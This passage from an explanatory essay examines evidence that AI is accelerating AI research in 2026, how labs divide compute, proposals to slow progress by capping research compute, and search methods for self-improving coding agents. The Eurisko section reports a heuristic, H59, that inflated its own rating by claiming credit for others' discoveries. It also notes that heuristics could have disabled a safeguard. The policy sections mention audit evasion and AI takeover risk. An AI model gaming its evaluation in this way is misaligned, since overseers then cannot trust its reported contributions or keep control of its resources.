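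Doubling research labour is too small a change to give a reliable estimate of $\sigma$. If labour and chips have equal weights, doubling labour on the same chips raises research effort 1.33-fold if $\sigma = 0.5$, 1.41-fold if it is 1, and 1.46-fold if it is 2. Managers can't guess the effect precisely enough to distinguish these cases, and a trial would need a huge number of teams to do so. With a hundred times the labour, research effort would rise about 2-fold, 10-fold or 30-fold, respectively. Only AI agents could make such a large increase affordable, though the result would also reflect their weaknesses as researchers.

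A good trial would also test whether experiments must grow with the models. One group of teams could try to improve a small model while another, with the same compute budget, tried to improve one a hundred times larger. If both groups found about the same number of improvements that worked on their own model, small experiments would be enough. If the second group found far fewer, Whitfill and Wu's frontier version would look more accurate. Ho and Whitfill point out that checking a result at the largest scale requires a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

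Even this might underestimate $\sigma$. Economists tend to find higher values over longer periods, perhaps because companies learn to organise their work around whatever input is plentiful. Human researchers might need years to do that, and a trial of a few weeks would miss it.

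## How strong the loop is in 2026

Without trials of that kind, researchers have to judge the loop from benchmark scores, company records and what staff say about their own work. They want to know how much AI has sped up AI progress and whether the acceleration is self-sustaining. A company could be improving its models twice as fast because of AI and still need more chips every year to maintain that pace.

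### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic's records in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they neither asked nor got to try the unreleased models.

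Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main evidence that METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7.

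The interval covers only the error in each model's score, so it understates the uncertainty in the result. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

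METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. Epoch AI had found that the best ECI score of any developer began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem in text before they answer. According to nostalgebraist, that was really a speed-up at OpenAI, and Anthropic had a very similar one in late 2025. Anthropic might simply have got the same benefit from the same training method a year or so later.

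METR's 80 per cent would contradict this, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for it, so outsiders can't compare the two explanations properly.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That leaves the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and that allowing for those chips cuts AI's share to less than half. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

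$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

Tadepalli's accounting is right for a loop that has to run on a fixed supply of chips. In other cases, one could credit AI with the extra chips, since it gave the company a reason to buy them.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too, along with METR's estimates of algorithmic progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. But METR reported that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

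The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. In August the company publicly put the speed-up below two. In the private version of the same document, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

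### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

A doubled pace does not tell us whether the loop could sustain itself, because Anthropic's chips and staff were growing throughout. Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer that question in September 2026, seven weeks before METR published. With all research inputs combined into a single research effort, their condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

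$$q \times c \times u > 1$$

Here $q$ is again the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort, $c$ is the number of ECI points a model gains when efficiency rises by a factor of $e$ (about 2.72), and $u$ is the proportional rise in research effort that comes with each extra ECI point.

They set $q$ at 1, because efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year. A comparison of models' scores with their training compute gave $c \approx 6.5$. The loop therefore sustains itself if

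$$u > \frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} \approx 0.15$$

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this calculation, moving from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

There is almost no direct evidence on $u$, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated it from a survey. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over the 16 points, that is

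$$u \approx \frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

The whole product is then about 0.56, so the loop has a little over half the threshold strength. Research effort would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over those 16 points for the loop to reach the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It also covers only labour, while research effort includes compute. In Greenblatt's formula, quadrupling labour with the same research compute gives only 2.1 times the progress, which would lower $u$ to about 5 per cent.

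Other changes would have the opposite effect. The 9 per cent is an average, and recent gains in capability probably help researchers more than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, $u$ would have been just over 15 per cent for those points.

The result is even more sensitive to the pace of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate from 2024, but they also cite one from 2026 that includes all stages of training and puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year. If research effort still triples each year, $q$ is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7 per cent, which the loop would already have passed. But companies have rapidly increased the compute they give to internal coding agents, so research effort may be more than tripling each year. If it grows fivefold a year while efficiency still triples, the threshold would be over 22 per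 cent.

The calculation also treats better algorithms and more training compute as interchangeable, although some algorithms help only at large scale. Davidson (2026) agrees in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this weakens the loop, but guesses that the effect is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, at nearly the same scale.

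The calibration therefore gives reasonable grounds to think that the loop was not self-sustaining on average between early 2025 and mid-2026. It provides little evidence about the end of 2026. METR's redacted estimates of algorithmic progress would have helped narrow down $q$.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

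A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps build its successors, and AI can do much of that work without speeding up progress. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need the extra help just to stay on its old trend. More frequent releases with a smaller gain in each would also leave the trend unchanged. The October report is better evidence about speed than the interview because it compares scores over time.

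The company may also have actually been getting less help from AI than Anthropic was. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that the company's speed-up was much lower because its models were worse at coding and at working as agents, though its staff might have been using Anthropic's models.

### Why the productivity figures disagree

Reported gains for individual workers vary far more than the estimates for whole companies:

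| What people measured | When | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Technical workers' own estimates, in a METR survey | early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic staff's own estimates of their output | March 2026 | 4 times |
| Code merged per Anthropic contributor per day | second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
| Anthropic staff's votes on how much faster they worked | October 2026 | 12 times |

Three of the four are self-reports, and people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 METR trial, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found it provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made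 Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that even the fourfold gain is very unlikely, if it means AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast.

Lines of code are easier to count but don't measure research. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold rise almost certainly an overstatement of the true gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what it would imply. If researchers used to spend a share $\beta$ of their time coding, code output has risen by a factor $M$, and AI helps with nothing else, the simplest model gives a total gain of

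$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

The gain stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding enormously faster for them to produce eight times as much, and that frees many hours for other work. If code is a good replacement, researchers will code nearly all day, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount.

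The quality of the code matters more. Developers in the 2025 trial wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Kwa corrects for that, assumes that AI speeds up important code less than trivial code, and gets a gain of about 2. Researchers also write things they would not have bothered with before, such as a web page showing how a project's tasks depend on each other. Kwa's best guess for Anthropic is about 2.5. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make software progress about 1.7 times as fast with the same research compute.

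Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers a much larger number from METR's result. Training compute contributes to progress, but its growth has not sped up, so algorithmic progress must have become two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must have increased by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra puts the gain needed by October at roughly tenfold.

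Cotra points out that this is close to the twelvefold figure from the staff polls, but those were emoji votes and can't add much support. Kwa's estimate was for the second quarter, so for both to be right, the gain from AI would have had to quadruple in about half a year. More likely, Kwa's figure is too low because it counts only help with code, or some of Anthropic's acceleration came from elsewhere, such as the extra research compute that Tadepalli describes.

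Benchmarks avoid the problems of self-reports, but most use tasks that a program can grade. Models may improve faster on those tasks because developers can train on similar ones. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures and found it on three, but not on an index built from a benchmark called WeirdML. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI. For the same models, the benchmark-based lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

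Part of that gap may come from Naam's method, since he inferred the benchmark lengths from ECI scores, and part may come from staff setting tasks that are unclear or impossible. But a gap of that size is a good reason not to read METR's 1.9 as a measure of general research ability. Benchmarks can also understate progress. Anthropic's are increasingly saturated, and once models solve nearly every task, further progress barely shows in the score. The title of METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes AI R&D-relevant model capabilities as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

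### Forecasts in late 2026

On 10 November the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid takeoff, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All of its forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029. The group now gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

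The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. An estimate like METR's can support a forecast of rapid progress, but it is weaker evidence for full automation, which requires AI to take over the parts of research where it still contributes little. If AI caused less than half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, the feedback that such a forecast relies on would be much weaker.

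However, one recent cautious forecast was too low. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's central estimate is well above that.

In September, Cunningham and colleagues thought self-sustaining acceleration was possible in the near future, but gave no date. They thought it would most likely start in narrow abilities such as coding and mathematics, and warned that shortages of compute or political opposition could prevent it. Local protests helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

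Naam is more sceptical of the short forecasts. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's benchmark had implied. These data are better evidence about everyday research than a benchmark trend, though they cover only a few months at one company. Anthropic has not published comparable data.

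## How an AI company divides its chips

Part of the disagreement about Anthropic's acceleration concerns how many chips the company gave its researchers as AI sped up their work. A company's supply of chips is roughly fixed each month, so giving researchers more leaves fewer for other purposes. The four main uses are the final training of models the company intends to release, experiments, AI agents that do research, and serving paying customers.

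### The last chip-hour

A standard rule in economics textbooks is to divide a scarce resource so that the last unit is worth the same in each use. Suppose the last chip-hour a company gives to experiments is worth $5 to it, and the last one it gives to customers is worth $3. Moving an hour from customers to experiments gains the company $2. The next hour moved gains a little less, because a sensible company runs its most promising experiments first and turns away its least profitable customers first. Once the two values are equal, the company gains nothing by moving more hours.

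Let $T$, $E$, $N$ and $S$ be the chip-hours for final training runs, experiments, research agents and paying customers, $C$ the total, and $V$ the value of everything the company gets from them. The rule is then

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial T} = \frac{\partial V}{\partial E} = \frac{\partial V}{\partial N} = \frac{\partial V}{\partial S} = \mu, \qquad T + E + N + S = C$$

The common value $\mu$ is also the most the company should pay to rent one more chip-hour. A use gets no chips if its first chip-hour would be worth less than $\mu$.

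Take just the two research uses, and suppose they produce research output

$$R = E^{0.6} N^{0.3}$$

One more chip-hour of experiments adds $0.6R/E$ to output, and one more chip-hour of agent work adds $0.3R/N$. These are equal when $E = 2N$, so the best split is two thirds to experiments and one third to agents. A company with 900 chips would therefore use 600 for experiments and 300 for agents, and an extra chip in either use would raise output by 0.1 per cent. If it instead gave 450 chips to each, an extra chip would add twice as much in experiments as in agent work.

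If better agents raise the second exponent to 0.6, the best split becomes half and half. A company that kept its old split would get about 7 per cent less research from the same chips, so a somewhat wrong split loses little research.

In this formula, making agents more efficient doesn't change the best split. If each chip does twice as much agent work, output rises by 23 per cent however the company divides its chips, and two thirds to one third is still best. For the best split to change, agents have to become more important to research, for example by taking over tasks that only people could do before. If experiments and agent work are poor substitutes for each other, the company should even give agents fewer chips as they become more efficient, because it would have more ideas than it could test.

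The change in the exponent also affects how the company divides chips between research and customers. The two exponents now add up to 1.2 instead of 0.9, so one per cent more chips for research gives 1.2 per cent more output. The company should therefore move chips from other uses to research. But with a total above 1, each chip added to research adds more output than the one before. If the company valued each unit of research equally, a split that satisfied the rule could be the worst one. Something else would have to limit research, such as the need to pay for the chips.

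### Customers as an investment

Chips that serve customers earn money, and the money can pay for more chips later. Let $m$ be the number of later chip-hours that the profit from one hour of service will buy, and $v$ the value today of one of those later hours. If customers matter only as a source of money, the company should serve them until the last hour of experiments is worth

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial E} = m\,v$$

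If an hour of service pays for two hours next year, and the company values each of those at 40 per cent of an hour of research today, then $mv$ is 0.8 and the hour should go to research. A company in a self-improvement loop might discount later hours that steeply because an early discovery speeds up the work that follows. But better software will also make each later hour more productive, which is a reason to serve customers now and do more research later.

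Anthropic's accounts give some idea of $m$. In October 2026 the company filed an S-1, the document an American company publishes before first selling shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), revenue in the first half of the year was $16.286 billion. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from the same filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of compute spending in that period. Each dollar spent on compute for them therefore brought in at least about $6.70. The last chip-hour probably earned less than this average, and the revenue also has to cover staff and other expenses.

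Even so, a company that cared only about this year's income would have given customers more chips. Anthropic wrote that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, and that it is "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that the company values an hour of chip time spent on research above the revenue that hour would earn from customers. That inference is reasonable if the chips can move between uses. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", though it also warns investors that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

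Anthropic was also not short of money in the short run. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Over the longer run, Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, while Forlini (2026) gives a lower figure in the headline *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Either sum is several times the cash on hand, so customers or new investors will have to supply the rest. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to close the self-improvement loop. If so, research helps it win the customers who will fund its later research.

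### Known shares and missing ones

Final training runs take a small part of research compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. Only about a tenth of the $5 billion went to the final runs of models it released. The totals come from press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. The cost of the final runs is also uncertain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days.

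Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, later published their research spending when they went public in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared it with the estimated cost of training their released models. Gan collects estimates of how much of all compute spending went to research and development:

| Company and period | Research and development as a share of all compute spending | Final training runs as a share of research and development compute |
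|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 75% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | – |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | – | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | – | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu expected followers to spend relatively more on final runs, since they can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many experiments. MiniMax's spending fits this expectation, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million, and excluding that model's family lowers the share for final runs to about 12 per cent. All these percentages are shares of spending, but final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

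If a company cared only about its next model, a tenth of its combined research and training compute would be far too little for the final training run. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples in a year and, as in Greenblatt's formula, grows 0.45 per cent faster with 1 per cent more research compute. That extra compute would make efficiency about half a per cent higher at the end of the year. The final run uses only a ninth as much compute as research, so the same chips would enlarge it by 9 per cent. But a discovery also helps every later model. The research category also includes generating training data and training unreleased models. Longer runs also delay a launch. Epoch AI thinks market pressure is the likely reason that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though its total spending on research compute was growing from about $5 billion a year to a projected $9 billion.

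The share that goes to research agents has probably changed the most. The median OpenAI researcher's agent use rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $50 a day in April, $150 in June and $600 in August, according to an OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026). Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI did what the rule recommends when agents become more useful. AI 2027's earlier *Compute Forecast* predicted that a leading company would use 35 per cent of its compute for research experiments and only 5 to 10 per cent to run the AI systems themselves. By the formula above, that split would be right if the exponent on experiments were 3.5 to 7 times the exponent on agent work.

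The OpenAI chart gives dollars per researcher, so it doesn't show what share of research compute the agents use. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on that share for any company, so outsiders cannot fill in all four uses. Outsiders also don't know what the experiments consist of, or how research spending has changed over time at most companies. The companies may not have precise figures either. Anthropic wrote that it assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Its estimate that about 6 per cent of research compute went to safety relied on staff's best-effort labels for a single week.

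### Slowing AI by moving chips to customers

If research compute drives the loop, a government could slow it by limiting that compute, without switching any chips off. The AI Futures Project has developed this idea in several steps. In August 2026, its *How to pace the US frontier* suggested, as the simplest option, a temporary pause that a regulator could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on inference. In November, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposed a more gradual cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, meaning any work that makes AI more capable. Most of the rest would go to customers, and some would go to safety.

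The cap depends on "verified compute allocation disclosures". First, the company logs every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip, the person responsible, and either the code and data or the model. If an agent starts another job, the log links the two. Next, the company converts different chips to a common unit and uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. The company then publishes the share of computing power that went to each category, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, an error estimate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capabilities work. Finally, an outside auditor checks the result.

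Dean and Larsen illustrate the change with made-up disclosures for one company:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer data used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that the time should be used to agree on something more durable.

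A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. If a company's compute grows that fast and a cap cuts the share used for capabilities research from 66 to 15 per cent, that research regains its original amount of compute in about 13 months. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for chips overall, this takes about 15 months. The cap therefore puts capabilities research roughly a year behind where it would have been, and the research stays behind only while the cap is in force.

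If a regulator restricted only training runs, researchers would still make discoveries. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that these would pile up unused and might cause a sudden burst of progress when training resumed, or leak to someone else in the meantime. A regulator could also impose a deployment lag, which would allow a company's researchers to use only models that are at least a set number of months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps on research compute as about as good as lags or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect over time. Tadepalli also argues from his analysis of Anthropic for restricting research compute. If labour and compute multiply each other, as in Greenblatt's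 formula, every gain in labour makes a chip-hour of research more valuable, so companies will keep moving chips to research unless something stops them.

### Cheating and other objections

According to Lifland, a company can defeat an audit by giving auditors a false account of the compute they can see, or by doing the forbidden work on compute they can't see. The second method includes bringing in research done elsewhere, for instance by models running outside the company. Dean and Larsen point out that projects can be misclassified without a deliberate lie, because staff who want chips for a project have an incentive to describe it as safety research. Executives might also deceive the auditors, or employees might deceive the executives. Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to carry legal liability, so that a chief executive has a strong motive to check them.

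Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since a cap would give companies much more reason to cheat. They argue that extra auditing could keep the error within about 6 per cent even then. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company capped at 15 per cent for capabilities research could report 15 per cent and use 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent more than the cap allows. That would weaken the slowdown but not remove it. The 6 per cent figure is an estimate for a system that no company has yet built. Separating safety research from capabilities research may be a harder problem, and Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition.

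A more basic problem is that customers pay for later research. In the example, the compute for customers rises 2.7-fold. If the company could sell all of it at today's prices, its revenue would also rise 2.7-fold, and it could buy far more chips. If its stock of chips grew to 3.3 times its old size, 20 per cent of it would provide as much capabilities research as 66 per cent of the old stock. A cap on research would therefore weaken the feedback loop that runs through research but strengthen the one that runs from capability through revenue to chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat the second as a feedback loop in its own right, and say that such loops may speed up progress even without a large effect on the wider economy.

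How much extra revenue AI companies would earn by moving chips from research to serving customers depends on prices. Gan cites estimates that, in the short run, a one per cent fall in the price of AI output raises demand by only slightly more than one per cent. If the figure is 1.1 per cent and every company sells 2.7 times as much, prices fall so far that total revenue rises by only about 9 per cent. Demand may respond more over a longer period. A single company that moved its chips while others didn't could probably sell more at close to the present price, because customers already want more than it can supply. The objection that a cap on research's share of chips would bring in money for more chips is therefore strongest against a cap that binds only one company, or one that stays at the same percentage for years. A regulator could address this by lowering the percentage as the stock of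 chips grows, or by capping the amount of research compute instead of the share.

In Gan's model, each month that a company runs a capable model adds some danger, so slower research would also increase the total risk if nobody learned anything about safety in the meantime. The safety research done during the delay makes it useful. Gan finds that the best place to take chips for that research depends on how the company already divides them. If capabilities research has a large share, taking one percentage point of the company's compute from it causes little delay. Under his central assumptions, capabilities research should supply the chips whenever it uses more than 64 per cent of compute. At least 73 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than paying customers, but that includes free users and the company's own use, so the research share could be below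 64 per cent. The answer also depends on how much customers would value extra compute, which Gan had to assume.

Political support is uncertain. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" AI would mean in practice and that many of the proposed mechanisms are flawed and hard to defend. Dean and Larsen's plan explains what pacing would involve more clearly than most, though they say they are not very confident in any particular detail. Foreign rivals are another worry, but Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States, with about nine times as much AI compute as China, has a large enough lead to slow down.

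Companies have not volunteered for a cap. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to internal controls and independent audits, but Gan notes that it does not specify what share of their chips should go to safety, research or customers. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company accepts outside evaluators but refuses to slow down unless the whole industry does.

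## How a search for better agents divides compute among rival versions

A single research project has to divide its compute too. When a program searches for a better agent, most of the variants it produces are no improvement, so it has to choose repeatedly which to test further and which to build new ones from. The variants share an owner, so they don't have to bid for compute as agents with separate owners might. But a poor rule for choosing among them can waste most of the compute on variants that never lead to a better agent.

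### Eurisko's ratings

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, from around 1980, was an early program of this kind. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding promising ideas, and could write new ones. In *EURISKO*, Lenat attributed the failure of his earlier program, AM, to its inability to write new heuristics.

Each concept and heuristic in Eurisko had a rated worth of up to 1,000, and those with higher ratings got more processor time. The science writer George Johnson describes how Eurisko, while designing fleets for a space-battle game, lowered the energy gun's worth from its initial 500 to 100 after discovering how easily armour protected a ship against it. Each concept also had a record of its creator. At first Lenat was listed in all these records, but more and more of them came to list the heuristic that had produced the concept.

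One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, and at first nobody could see why. Whenever another heuristic made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. It had found nothing itself, yet its rating gave it high priority for processor time. Heuristics could change Eurisko's code, so they could also have disabled an ordinary safeguard, and Lenat eventually put a small part of the program where no heuristic could alter it.

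### Successive halving

Suppose a search has 16 variants and 64 units of compute to test them with. The obvious plan is to give each variant 4 units. Successive halving instead tests all of them briefly, drops the worse half, doubles the testing for the rest, and repeats:

| Round | Variants | Units each | Units used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 |

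The better of the last two versions wins. By then, each has received 15 units of testing, nearly four times what it would have received under the equal split.

Suppose one unit of compute runs ten test tasks, and one variant can solve 60 per cent of such tasks while the other 15 can each solve 40 per cent. If each variant gets 4 units, the best one scores highest about 77 per cent of the time; otherwise, at least one of the others matches or beats it by luck. Successive halving, with results added up across rounds, finds the best variant about 85 per cent of the time. Most of its failures happen in the first round, because the best variant has roughly an 11 per cent chance of landing in the worse half after only ten tasks.

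The rule can also eliminate variants that would do well with more compute. Some improvements, like the switch to transformers that Gundlach and colleagues studied, help much more at large scale than at small scale. A variant with such an improvement could look ordinary after one unit and never get the eight units that would reveal its value. Starting with eight variants instead of 16 would make the first test nearly three times as long for the same total compute, but the search would try only half as many ideas.

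### Bandit rules

Successive halving needs all its variants at the start, whereas a self-improvement loop keeps producing new ones. Each unit of compute can go to a variant that has done well so far or to one that nobody knows much about. Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler with several machines and a limited number of coins has to learn which machine pays best while losing as little as possible on the others.

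One popular solution is Thompson sampling. If variant $i$ has passed $s_i$ tests and failed $f_i$, the program draws a random number from a bell-like distribution around its success rate, which gets narrower as the tests accumulate:

$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(1+s_i,\ 1+f_i)$$

The variant with the highest draw gets the next test, and the program then updates its record and draws again.

If one variant has passed 60 of 100 tests and a new one has not been tested, the new one's draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it gets the next test 40 per cent of the time. If it fails its first three tests, its chance of getting the next test drops to 3 per cent. The rule thus quickly reduces a bad new variant's chance of being tested, but never to zero.

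### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-editing coding system described at the beginning, uses staged tests and its own rule for choosing parents. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started it with one simple agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The system then produced 80 new agents, two or four at a time depending on the benchmark. Only about half of them could still edit code, and the archive kept all of those, however low their scores.

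The chance that an archived agent becomes a parent is proportional to the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of test tasks it solves and $n$ is the number of its children that can edit code. The first factor favours good scores, and the second favours agents that the search has rarely built on. An agent that solves half its tasks and has four such children has a weight of 0.10. An agent that solves only 30 per cent but has no children has a weight of 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to build on the weaker one.

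Testing resembled successive halving, except that agents advanced by meeting set thresholds instead of a fixed share advancing each round. The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects. Each new agent first attempted 10 tasks. If it showed that it could edit code, it attempted another 50. If it then solved more than 40 per cent and ranked among the best two in the archive, it attempted 140 more.

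The best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent for the first one. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best agents could edit part of a file without rewriting the whole file, and made several attempts at a task before choosing one. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent, against 19 per cent for the original. The Polyglot agent's advantage over the original was barely more than one percentage point with either of two Claude models, so its improvements were mostly specific to the model used in the search.

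The Polyglot score also shows that picking a winner by its test results can overstate its ability. The best agent solved 38 per cent of the 50 tasks used to select it but only 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark. When a search takes the highest of many noisy scores, it selects for luck as well as ability. The agents had also studied logs from those 50 tasks before making their changes, so some of the changes may have suited those tasks better than others.

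Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three simpler searches:

| Search | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Keeping weaker agents seems to help. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a search that always built on the top scorer would probably have abandoned that line.

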